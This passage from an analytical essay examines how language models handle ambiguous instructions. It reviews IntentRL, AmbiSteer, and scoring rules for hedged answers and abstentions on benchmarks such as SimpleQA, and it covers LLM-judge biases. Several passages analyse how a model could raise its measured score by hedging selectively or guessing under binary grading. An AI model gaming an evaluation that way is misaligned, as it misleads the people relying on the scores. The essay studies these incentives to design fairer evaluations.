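Saparina and Lapata trained a model to write up to five pairs, each with a reading stated in words and the answer that follows from it. In one example, a passage lists the states that ruled Silesia. The user asks when Bohemia ruled there, then asks "What other state ruled it?" The response gives Greater Moravia as Bohemia's predecessor, the early Polish state as its successor, and the Holy Roman Empire as the ruler in the 14th century.

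The training needs only the correct answers, without any descriptions of the readings. For each question, the model writes 16 responses, and a program matches the answers one to one with the key. Database queries count as equal if they return the same data, while text answers get partial credit for shared words. The reward depends on the type of question:

ambiguous question: reward = total similarity of matched answers / answers in the key

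clear question: reward = similarity of the matched answer / answers in the response

Extra answers to an ambiguous question are not penalized, and if the question has two readings, a correct second answer adds 0.5 to the reward. A second answer to a clear question halves the reward, a loss of 0.5 if the first answer was correct. If a model has one correct answer and can't tell the two types of question apart, whether a second answer raises its expected reward depends on the mix of questions. Saparina and Lapata repeated ambiguous questions until they outnumbered clear ones three to one. At that ratio, a second answer raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-three chance of matching the other reading of an ambiguous question. With the original mix, in which most questions were clear, it never does. Consistent with this, when they trained without rebalancing, full coverage fell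 from 61.0% to 15.5% on one test set and from 74.1% to 9.2% on another.

They tested the trained model, IntentRL, on three sets. Abg-CoQA has 123 ambiguous and 932 clear questions about short passages. Ambrosia has 131 ambiguous and 309 clear requests for database queries. AmbiQT has 1,954 ambiguous database requests, which they used to test the model after training it on Ambrosia alone. They compared IntentRL, which has 4 billion parameters, with models including the same Qwen3 model without this training, a version with 235 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4. "Prompted" models were told to list the readings. All scores are percentages.

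| Method | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Full coverage | Recall, clear | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Abg-CoQA* | | | | | |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 62.3 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 77.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking, prompted | 66.2 | 49.7 | 50.4 | 82.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to copy correct answers | 48.1 | 70.3 | 20.3 | 77.6 | 70.6 |
| IntentRL, asking first | 73.1 | 56.4 | 55.3 | – | – |
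| IntentRL | 78.1 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 90.9 | 40.7 |
| *Ambrosia* | | | | | |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 22.5 | 30.8 | 3.8 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort, prompted | 50.3 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 82.2 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to copy correct pairs | 68.5 | 75.6 | 58.8 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| IntentRL, asking first | 76.2 | 75.0 | 63.4 | – | – |
| IntentRL | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 88.7 | 74.7 |
| *AmbiQT* | | | | | |
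| Qwen3 235B Instruct, prompted | 60.5 | 63.2 | 38.2 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to copy correct pairs | 32.9 | 51.4 | 9.1 | – | – |
| IntentRL | 66.9 | 58.2 | 49.1 | – | – |

IntentRL has the highest recall and full coverage on all three sets. Its lead is especially large on Ambrosia, where ambiguous requests have two or three readings, 2.3 on average. A model that always gave one correct query would have a recall of about 45% on these requests, and GPT-5.4 barely exceeds that. Even ten separate answers from the untrained 4B model, taken together, never included every reading of an ambiguous Ambrosia request.

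The results on clear questions are less impressive. On clear Abg-CoQA questions, IntentRL's precision, which shows whether the model avoided giving extra answers, is 40.7%, almost the same as before training. Saparina and Lapata take its 90.9% recall as a sign that it recognizes when a question has one meaning, but extra answers can only raise recall. If at most one answer per question counted as correct, the model gave about 2.2 answers to each clear question, compared with 1.9 before training. On Ambrosia, the same calculation gives about 1.2 answers both before and after training, so the rise in precision there, from 18.8% to 74.7%, seems to come from better queries rather than fewer of them.

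Repeated answers explain some of the low precision. For the request about horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, IntentRL wrote five queries, four of which express the same reading. With one-to-one matching, two correct readings among five answers give a precision of 0.4. A program that runs the queries and deletes repeated results would raise precision to 1 and leave the user three fewer queries to read. Removing repeats is harder for text answers.

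Each reading also has to fit the answer paired with it. Three annotators checked these pairs for 30 ambiguous questions from Abg-CoQA and 30 from Ambrosia. They judged that the reading explained the answer in 90.0% of cases on Abg-CoQA and 91.7% on Ambrosia. They judged the fit even when the answer was wrong, because a user can reject a wrong answer more easily if its reading is clear.

### Is listing better than asking?

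Saparina and Lapata compared listing with a procedure in which the model drafts the readings, asks a clarifying question, receives every reply that a simulated user can generate, and answers each one. The evaluator then pools the answers. Even when IntentRL both drafted the readings and answered the replies, asking gave lower full coverage than listing, by about 6 points on Abg-CoQA and 11 on Ambrosia.

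This is weak evidence against asking, because IntentRL was trained to list but never to ask. Without that training, the 4B model reached full coverage on Ambrosia more often when it asked (8.4%) than when it listed (3.8%), though asking did worse on Abg-CoQA. Pooling also removes the main benefit of a question, that each user reads only the answer they want. And if the simulated user omits a reply, the procedure misses a reading that a real user would have supplied.

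A comparison with ACT, an earlier method that trains models to ask clarifying questions, has a similar weakness because ACT used an older model. On Abg-CoQA, the average similarity to the answer key was 83.0% for IntentRL's answers and 75.1% for ACT's. The comparison with DisambigParse is more direct. DisambigParse also lists readings, but it uses separate models to find them and to write the queries. On Ambrosia, it found at least one reading for 87.8% of ambiguous requests but every reading for only 30.5%. Its precision was 26.3%, compared with 77.5% for IntentRL, so IntentRL's users would have far fewer wrong queries to read.

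### Listing only where it is needed

Riedler and colleagues tried to get a model to give several answers only when a question is ambiguous, without retraining it. Their method, AmbiSteer, changes the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while writing. They paired responses that acknowledge an ambiguity with responses that settle on one object, and averaged the difference in activations between them. Adding this difference while the model writes makes it more likely to list objects or ask a clarifying question, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to settle on one object. AmbiSteer adds the difference when a small classifier predicts that the question is ambiguous, and subtracts it otherwise.

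They tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each on questions about pictures, using ClearVQA for clarifying questions and AQuA for lists. With both a prompt and the added difference, the models asked a clarifying question or listed answers for 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3% of clear ones. With the classifier in control, these figures fell to 73.6% and 17.0%, and the share of questions handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%. A model that never asked or listed would score 50% on these balanced sets, only 9 points below the version without the classifier.

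On AQuA alone, the average across models was 63.6% with the prompt and 79.9% with AmbiSteer. A perfect classifier would have raised AmbiSteer's average only to 83.3%, since the actual one was right 93.8% of the time. AQuA's regular wording may make classification easier than it would be with real users. The main comparison also leaves out a simpler option, giving the model the listing prompt only when the classifier detects an ambiguity, so it is hard to know how much of the gain requires changing activations.

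A response that lists several answers can still get them wrong. One annotator checked 50 responses per model to ambiguous AQuA questions. For each model, 26 to 31 responses listed several objects and described them correctly, while another 9 to 16 listed several objects but contained factual errors. Scoring only whether a response lists several objects would give both groups credit, so an evaluator also has to check each answer in the list.

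### How much credit coverage deserves

A response with both customer lists gets full marks for recall, but the user still has to find the right one. Researchers have studied a similar problem with classifiers for years. Some classifiers output a set of possible categories when the right one is uncertain, and to compare them fairly with ordinary classifiers, researchers have to assign each set a value.

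One way to score a set of k options that contains the correct one is to give it 1/k. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this score from a betting game. A betting house accepts only bets on single options and pays 1 for a correct one. The classifier may divide its bets among its k options, and the house may choose how often each option is correct. If the classifier bets less on one option than on the others, the house can make that option correct every time. The classifier's only safe strategy is therefore to bet equally on all k options, which earns 1/k.

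This method gives the same value to a physician who always names every possible disease and one who names a single disease at random. Zaffalon and colleagues argue that the first physician offers more, because her answer always includes the correct disease. They therefore let the value depend on how strongly the decision-maker dislikes unpredictable results, and keep this in the journal version, *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (2012). *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) applies the idea, valuing a set of two options that contains the correct one at 0.65 to 0.80.

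Such scores, called utility-discounted accuracy, are still commonly used, according to *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026). The right discount is a matter of preference, and *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes two procedures to find out how a particular user values sets.

These discounts fit multi-reading answers poorly. When there are two possible diagnoses, neither the patient nor the physician knows which is correct, but someone who asked for a clean customer list knows whether different spellings were supposed to count. If the lists are clearly labeled, that person can pick the right one without a random draw and loses only the effort of reading. On a scale where one point stands for ten minutes, a credit of 0.5 means the second list wastes five minutes. Even a credit of 0.80 means it wastes two minutes,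 which is a long time to skip a list of three or five rows.

A better starting point is the reading cost b from the chat example, deducted for each list beyond the first:

credit = 1 − (k − 1)b

The next table compares this credit with two general formulas that *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) lists for sets, using b = 0.1.

| Lists in the response | 1/k | F1 | Reading cost only |
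|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

F1 here treats only the user's own reading as correct, unlike the F1 over all the readings in a key. A clarifying question in the chat scores 0.85, so an answer that covers several readings scores higher than the question when it has two lists, but not when it has three. With longer lists, b would be higher, and a deduction per word, as in the training by Berant and colleagues, may describe the effort better than a deduction per list.

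Covering every reading can make a response worse, because each added list takes time to read. Suppose an instruction has three readings with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the penalty b is 0.10 for each list after the first. Suppose also that users whose reading is missing notice this and get no value from the response. Lists for the two most likely readings satisfy 95% of users and score 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Three lists satisfy everyone but score 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The two-list response is better, although its recall is only 0.67. Under these assumptions, another list is worth adding only if the probability of its reading exceeds b.

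The value of b is an assumption here. Saparina and Lapata compared formats only by automatic scores and left users' preferences to later work. Coverage credit doesn't measure which reading the model would have adopted, so it shouldn't count towards the intended-reading rate without a separate rule.

### When the user can't pick out the right list

The case for generous credit assumes that a person who knows the intended reading sees both lists and chooses between them. If a mailing program receives the response instead, it may load the first list, and the response then deserves no more credit than giving only that list without comment. If the program picks at random, the expected score with L = 1 is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Even 1/k is then too generous, because it includes no penalty for a wrong result. Saparina and Lapata point out that software can follow several readings in parallel. This works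 well for database queries that only look up data, though someone still has to choose among the results.

A person may also overlook the second list, especially if the first has six thousand rows. Let n be the probability that the user notices both lists, and suppose that a user who doesn't notice relies on the first one. If the likelier reading comes first (p = 0.8), the expected score is:

0.90n + 0.60(1 − n)

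At n = 0.8 this is 0.84. The score is below the 0.85 for a clarifying question when n is under about 0.83, and below the 0.832 for a stated assumption when n is under about 0.77. If the less likely reading comes first, relying on that list is worth −0.60, and the score at n = 0.8 drops to 0.60. A sentence at the top such as "There are two versions below" can therefore matter more than a third list. An evaluator should record whether the response has such a notice and which reading comes first.

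Coverage is also a poor goal when one reading is harmful to carry out. "How do I get into Anna Meyer's account?" could come from a support worker restoring a customer's access or from someone who wants to break in. A response that answers both readings gives instructions for breaking in, whoever asked. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, listing too many readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That is reasonable when the danger is a misunderstanding, but here one of the answers is itself dangerous. The evaluator should remove the harmful reading from the recall calculation and penalize any response that answers it.

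### When covering is impossible

Some actions exclude each other, such as keeping and deleting the same row, or sending a customer two conflicting final invoices. The agent can prepare both versions and wait, but the delay counts against it, as it did for the overnight agent. If an action is easy to undo, the agent can carry out one version and offer the other. For an irreversible action, recall over readings is the wrong score, because a model could raise its recall only by doing something the user didn't want.

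Listing every reading becomes impractical when there are many. In AQuA, the expected response is a list when there are two or three possible targets and a question when there are more. Saparina and Lapata cap the number of readings at five, and report that about 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than that, with a maximum of 41. Stelmakh and colleagues dropped 417 questions with more than six readings from ASQA because a coherent paragraph could hardly cover them all. ASQA scores therefore don't show how a model handles questions with that many readings, where listing works worst.

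When an instruction has several separate ambiguities, the number of possible readings multiplies. If the request for a clean customer list also leaves open whether to include inactive customers and whether to keep the oldest or newest record, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. An answer with all eight lists would score 0.30 at b = 0.1, while asking three questions in the chat would score at least 0.55. For such cases, Saparina and Lapata suggest combining the two approaches by having the model offer the most likely readings as options and let the user write in another.

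## How hedged answers distort a score of which reading was adopted

The *intended-reading rate* is the share of items on which a model acts on the intended reading. It is simple to compute for a model that acts on exactly one reading of each item. If a model sometimes returns both customer lists, or asks which one the user wants, the evaluator needs a rule for scoring those responses, and that rule can determine which model scores highest.

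Suppose two models each receive 100 ambiguous instructions. Model A acts on the intended reading 70 times and on the literal reading 30 times. Model B acts on the intended reading 45 times and on the literal reading 5 times, and hedges on the other 50.

### The price hidden in each rule

| Rule for hedges | Model A | Model B | Price of a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 70% | 45% | 1 |
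| Count them as right | 70% | 95% | 0 |
| Give half credit | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Drop them | 70% | 90% | 0.1 for B |

The hedging penalty is the number of points a model loses by hedging on an item instead of acting on the intended reading. For the first three rules, it is one minus the credit for a hedge. Dropping the hedges leaves B with 45 successes on 50 items, or 90%. B would get the same score if each of its 50 hedges earned 0.9 points, so the penalty is 0.1 per hedge, which is B's error rate on the items where it committed. A less accurate model loses more per hedge. If B had split its 50 commitments evenly between the two readings, the penalty would be 0.5.

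If a hedged answer gets half credit, a model has no reason to hedge when there are only two readings, because the likelier reading has a probability of at least 0.5 and committing to it scores at least half a point on average. If hedged answers get full credit, a model that hedges on everything scores 100%. If the evaluator excludes hedged answers from the score, a model can raise its score by hedging wherever its chance of success is below its average, until it commits only on the few items it is surest of.

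B's intended-reading rate is 45% by definition, because a hedge acts on neither reading. That figure doesn't show which reading B would follow if it had to choose. B might have followed the literal reading on all 50 hedged items or the intended reading on all 50, so the evaluator should report a range of 45% to 95%. A's 70% falls inside this range, so the evaluator can't rank the two models from these data.

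### Dropping hedges makes the test easier

Models are likely to hedge on harder items, so dropping hedges also changes which items count. Suppose a model picks the intended reading on 90% of 50 easy items and 40% of 50 hard ones. If it commits to one reading on every item, it scores (45 + 20)/100 = 65%. If it hedges on every hard item and the evaluator drops those items, it scores 90%, although it is no better at understanding the instructions. Its counts are then the same as B's, so B might score lower than A if it had to commit on every item.

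Comparing the models on the same items removes part of this advantage. Suppose A chose the intended reading on 47 of the 50 items where B committed to one reading, and on 23 of the other 50. On the shared items, A scores 94% and B scores 90%. This comparison is fair, but it covers only the half of the test that was easy for B.

The way hedged answers are counted can change published rankings a lot. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 short factual questions. Claude Opus 4 ranked ninth by the share of all questions answered correctly, at 19.2%. It declined or hedged on 64.5% of the questions. It ranked second by accuracy on the questions it attempted, at 54.1%, just ahead of GPT-5 at 53.8%. But GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions, including many that Claude did not attempt. To compare the two models' factual knowledge, an evaluator would need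 GPT-5's score on the questions Claude attempted.

Counting non-answers as wrong hides how often a model gives false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about entities in a knowledge graph, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers 38.80% of the time. But Llama gave false answers 30.00% of the time and Gemma 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often.

### How factual-question benchmarks grade non-answers

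Researchers who test factual knowledge have faced this problem for longer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one correct answer each. A language model grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. From these grades they compute the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and an F-score that combines the two:

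F = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + 2 × incorrect + not attempted)

If B's hedges count as not attempted, its F-score is 90/150 = 60%, compared with 70% for A. This rule also penalizes hedging, because a non-answer earns half of the model's own F-score. B therefore gets 0.3 points per hedge, 0.7 less than for a correct answer. As with Ask-F1, a guess raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so B would gain from any guess with better than a 30% chance. Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score encourages guessing, but they put the threshold at 50%.

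The two versions of SimpleQA treat an answer with several candidates differently. Both grading prompts include an example response that offers three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's children, one of them correct, and doesn't choose. Under the 2024 prompt, this response is incorrect. Haas and colleagues changed the rule so that such a response counts as not attempted unless it eventually commits to one candidate, which the grader then judges. If all 50 of B's hedges were of this kind, its accuracy on attempted questions would be 45% under the old prompt and 90% under the new one.

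Neither rule suits ambiguous instructions. SimpleQA's questions have one answer, so listing three candidates shows that the model can't identify it. A model that returns two customer lists may have identified the correct rows for each and lack only information about which list the user wants. SimpleQA also puts a request for context ("which Obama?") in the same category as "I don't know", and *Cortex* (2026) uses a variant that adds answers too vague to make a factual claim to that category. An evaluator of ambiguous instructions has to distinguish these responses because they burden the user differently.

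The fixed penalty for errors that Wei and colleagues suggest in place of the F-score does carry over. It is the scale used in the customer-list calculations, where a non-answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. Adding L to each value and dividing by 1 + L makes it comparable with the rules for hedges. A hedge then scores L/(1 + L) on a scale from 0 for wrong to 1 for right.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use L = 1, which is equivalent to half credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Their index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so A and B tie at 40. They acknowledge that a model abstaining on all 6,000 questions would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36 models they tested.

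Some scores make it hard to see how much a model is penalized for abstaining. *KARL* (2026) uses a reliability score that gives false answers more weight the more questions a model answers, so two models can receive different penalties for the same abstention. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, is easier to interpret because it never counts a declined answer as correct, but reports declines separately from confident errors. It separates them because a clinic can pass a declined question to a person.

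### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Most benchmarks still give no credit for a non-answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same for four older benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. Under such grading, guessing never scores worse than admitting doubt or asking for clarification.

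Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the prompt, a confidence threshold t and the penalty for a mistake, L = t/(1 − t). Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) On the scale from 0 to 1, a non-answer earns t.

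For the customer list, the prompt could apply these penalties when the model follows the wrong reading. If the more likely reading has a probability of 0.8, committing to it has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 at a threshold of 0.75, so the model should commit. At a threshold of 0.9, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should hedge. Running the item at several thresholds shows whether the model hedges more as the penalty rises.

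The proposal makes the evaluator state a penalty that would otherwise stay hidden. It is also fair to models, because they receive the rules before they respond. Kalai and colleagues argue that when the prompt leaves out the threshold, no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always correct.

Other parts of Kalai and colleagues' analysis don't apply here. They exclude ambiguous intentions from their definition of an error, as when a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model takes the question to be about cellphones. The score of zero they give "I don't know" is also too low for a response with both customer lists, because that response contains the correct result.

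A penalty for "the wrong reading" also reveals that the instruction may have more than one. In DiscoBench, a hint about ambiguity nearly doubled the number of questions agents asked, and a stated penalty could have a similar effect. The evaluator should therefore use the same wording on clear control items and run the whole test once without it. A model may also fail to adapt to the numbers. The untrained models of Berant and colleagues failed to adapt even when they first wrote out which response would earn the highest reward.

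### What judges do with hedges

The counts for A and B assume that the judge labels every response correctly. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" affect a judge's verdict when the answer stays the same. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain answer | Same answer with expressed doubt |
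|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 |

Four of the five judges became harsher, and GPT-4 Turbo became slightly more lenient. Human judges' accuracy barely differed between plain answers (87.3%) and doubtful ones (87.0%), though each group graded only 100 answers.

If GPT-4o made the same errors on model A's responses, it would put A's rate at about 70% for plain answers, because wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted results would roughly cancel out. If A expressed doubt in every response, the measured rate would fall to about 55%, even though its lists were the same.

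Comparing two responses can make the bias worse. Llama 3 70B was steady when it graded single answers, but when it compared outputs from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, its preference for GPT-4o fell from 58.6% to 22.8% once GPT-4o's outputs expressed doubt. The judges in this study are old, and the phrases expressed doubt about facts rather than about what a user meant. The study therefore shows a risk worth testing for, but we can't use it to predict how a current judge would treat two customer lists.

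**Credit for the first reading.** A judge that has to name one reading may choose whichever comes first. Such a judge gives B 80% if B puts the intended reading first in 35 of its 50 hedges, but 55% if B puts it first in only 10, even though the lists differ only in order. The evaluator can test for this by swapping the two lists in a sample of responses and checking whether the labels change.

**Footnotes about the other reading.** Suppose A adds "Different spellings may also be duplicates" to each of its 30 five-row lists. A lenient judge might accept them all, raising A's score from 70% to 100%, but the users who wanted three rows would still have five. The judge should determine which list the user received before reading the footnote. If a model also adds the same footnote to unambiguous control items, it is probably doing so by habit.

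Some evaluators may reward a stated assumption only if the model chose the intended reading. Suppose two models each choose the intended reading on 70 of 100 items. One states its assumption only on those 70 items, and the other only on the 30 it gets wrong. The first gets credit for 70 assumptions and the second for none, even though only the second model's users have a chance to notice a mistake. If they catch 70% of the mistakes, they catch 21 of the 30.

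A grading prompt for factual answers won't fix these problems. Under one prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), the judge first compares the "committed answer" with the reference, which is a good rule for handling footnotes, and then looks for false statements about the thing asked. If the reference is the three-row list, the judge could mistake a correctly labeled five-row list for a false statement.

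Haas and colleagues offer a useful way to find unstable labels. They had the judge grade each response ten times with a setting that makes its output more random, then read the responses whose grades differed most. Soft refusals and hedges were among the recurring causes of disagreement. But this check can't detect a consistent bias, such as always crediting the first list, so the evaluator still needs the swapped copies.

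### Recording the reading and the disclosure separately

Most of the distortions above arise because a single label has to cover both what the model did and what it told the user. The coder already records both when labeling a response, and the evaluator should also keep them separate in the score, with one field for the reading the model acted on and another for whether the user can tell from the response that another reading was possible.

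| Response to "Remove the duplicates from the customer list" | Reading acted on | Other reading disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| "Done. 5 rows remain." | Literal | No |
| "Done. 3 rows remain." | Intended | No |
| "I merged different spellings of the same person. 3 rows remain." | Intended | Yes |
| "5 rows remain. Different spellings may also be duplicates." | Literal | Yes |
| "List A has 5 rows if only identical rows count. List B has 3 if spellings may differ." | Both | Yes |
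| "Should I also remove different spellings?" | None yet | Yes |
| "It depends on what you mean by duplicates." | None | Yes |
| "I can't edit customer data." | None | No |

A list now gets the same first entry with or without a footnote, and disclosure counts whether or not the model chose the intended reading. If a model asks a clarifying question and returns the right list after the reply, the evaluator should record that result separately, because the user has already told the model which reading to follow.

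The two fields also give the share of items on which the model followed the literal reading without disclosing the other, which is the counterpart of the confident-error rate in *AusClinBench*. If A disclosed the other reading in 3 of its 30 literal responses and B in none of its 5, the rates are 27% and 5%. This rate doesn't depend on how much credit hedges receive, but it is zero for a model that hedges on everything, so the evaluator should also report the share of hedges.

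### Making the model choose

The interval from 45% to 95% is wide because nobody knows which reading B would have chosen on half the items. One remedy is to rerun the test with an instruction such as "Return exactly one list and don't ask questions." Every item then gets one reading, and both models do the same task.

The instruction also removes the behavior under test and may change which reading the model chooses. A model that can't ask may take the safer reading instead of the likelier one, as it should in the live database, so a forced choice on such an item measures caution as well as understanding.

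The evaluator can estimate how much the instruction affects the model's choices by looking at items where the model chose one reading without it. If A chose the intended reading on 70 of these items in the original test but only 60 in the forced one, the forced scores aren't a good guide to its ordinary behavior. A form with space for only one list may affect the model's choices less than a sentence that forbids questions.

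Another remedy is for the evaluator to reply "Please give me just one version" when B hedges. This leaves the first response intact and affects only the hedged items. Suppose B then chooses the intended reading 28 times and the literal reading 17 times, and still doesn't choose on 5 items. Its interval narrows to 73–78%. That is above A's 70%, but with 100 items a lead this small could easily be due to chance.

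The follow-up measures what B chooses after it has written out both readings. Writing them out may help B notice the better one, or B may simply repeat its first list. A doesn't get this second look. To check how much this matters, the evaluator can send A a neutral message such as "Please give me your final version" and count how often A switches readings. The message should not suggest that the first response was wrong or which reading the user prefers.

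A third option is to have the model state a probability for each reading. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes a prompt that has models spread confidence over the options of a multiple-choice question. For the customer list, a model might put 0.8 on merging spellings and 0.2 on removing only identical rows. These stated probabilities may not match what the model does when given the instruction, and asking for them reveals both readings to the model. If the score is the probability given to the intended reading, the model does best by putting 1 on the more likely reading, so the evaluator should use a rule that rewards the model for reporting the probabilities it actually assigns, such as one based on squared error.

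Of these methods, the follow-up interferes least with the original response, so it is the best one to try first for narrowing the interval. The forced choice is a useful check on it. If both methods give about the same rate for B, the exact wording probably matters little.

### Plotting the score against the price

When more runs are impossible, the evaluator can leave the existing labels alone and calculate the score at every price from 0 to 1. If w is the price of a hedge, the score is:

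score = (intended + (1 − w) × hedged) / all items

| Price of a hedge | Model A | Model B | Always hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 0% |

B scores higher than A when the penalty for hedging is below 0.5, and lower when it is above 0.5. When the penalty is below 0.1, a model that hedges on everything scores higher than both.

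Rankings in published results flip in the same way. *FACTS Parametric*, a set of 2,104 factual questions described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), grades non-answers as hedges. The next table gives the percentages of correct answers and non-answers for three pairs of older models, with the weight on non-answers at which each pair would tie.

| Benchmark | Fewer non-answers | More non-answers | Price at which they tie |
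|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o (38.2 correct, 1.0 non-answers) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28.9, 35.0) | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-5 (50.9, 5.4) | Claude Opus 4 (19.2, 64.5) | 0.46 |
| FACTS Parametric | o3 (57.0, 1.9) | GPT-5 (55.7, 13.3) | 0.89 |

The model with more non-answers scores higher whenever the penalty for a non-answer is below the level at which the two models tie. On FACTS Parametric, o3 leads GPT-5 only if a non-answer is nearly as bad as an error, so GPT-5 is the better choice for most purposes. GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4 depends much more on the penalty. Intervals are less informative for models with many non-answers. GPT-5 mini gave 16.0% correct answers and 67.6% non-answers on FACTS Parametric, so its interval runs from 16.0% to 83.6% and contains the scores of nearly every other model on the list.

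The evaluator can use the deductions measured earlier to narrow the range of penalties for hedging. Dividing a deduction by 1 + L turns it into a penalty. In the chat example L is 1, so the penalty is 0.05 for returning both lists and 0.075 for asking. A vague "it depends" gives the user no result, so it loses the full point and its penalty is 0.5. B scores 92.5% and easily beats A if its 50 hedges are pairs of lists, but the two models tie if all the hedges are vague. The evaluator should therefore give each kind of hedge its own penalty.

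With a penalty of 0.05 for returning both lists, a model that always did so would score 95% and beat B, because all 100 items are ambiguous. If the evaluator adds 100 clear control items, and A and B get all of them right without hedging, B's average rises to 96.25% and A's to 85%, while the model that always hedges stays at 95%.

The evaluator calculates a penalty curve after the test, so the curve doesn't affect the model's behavior. With a realistic penalty, it measures how useful the responses are, but it can't show which reading B would have chosen. Only a forced choice or a follow-up can show that.
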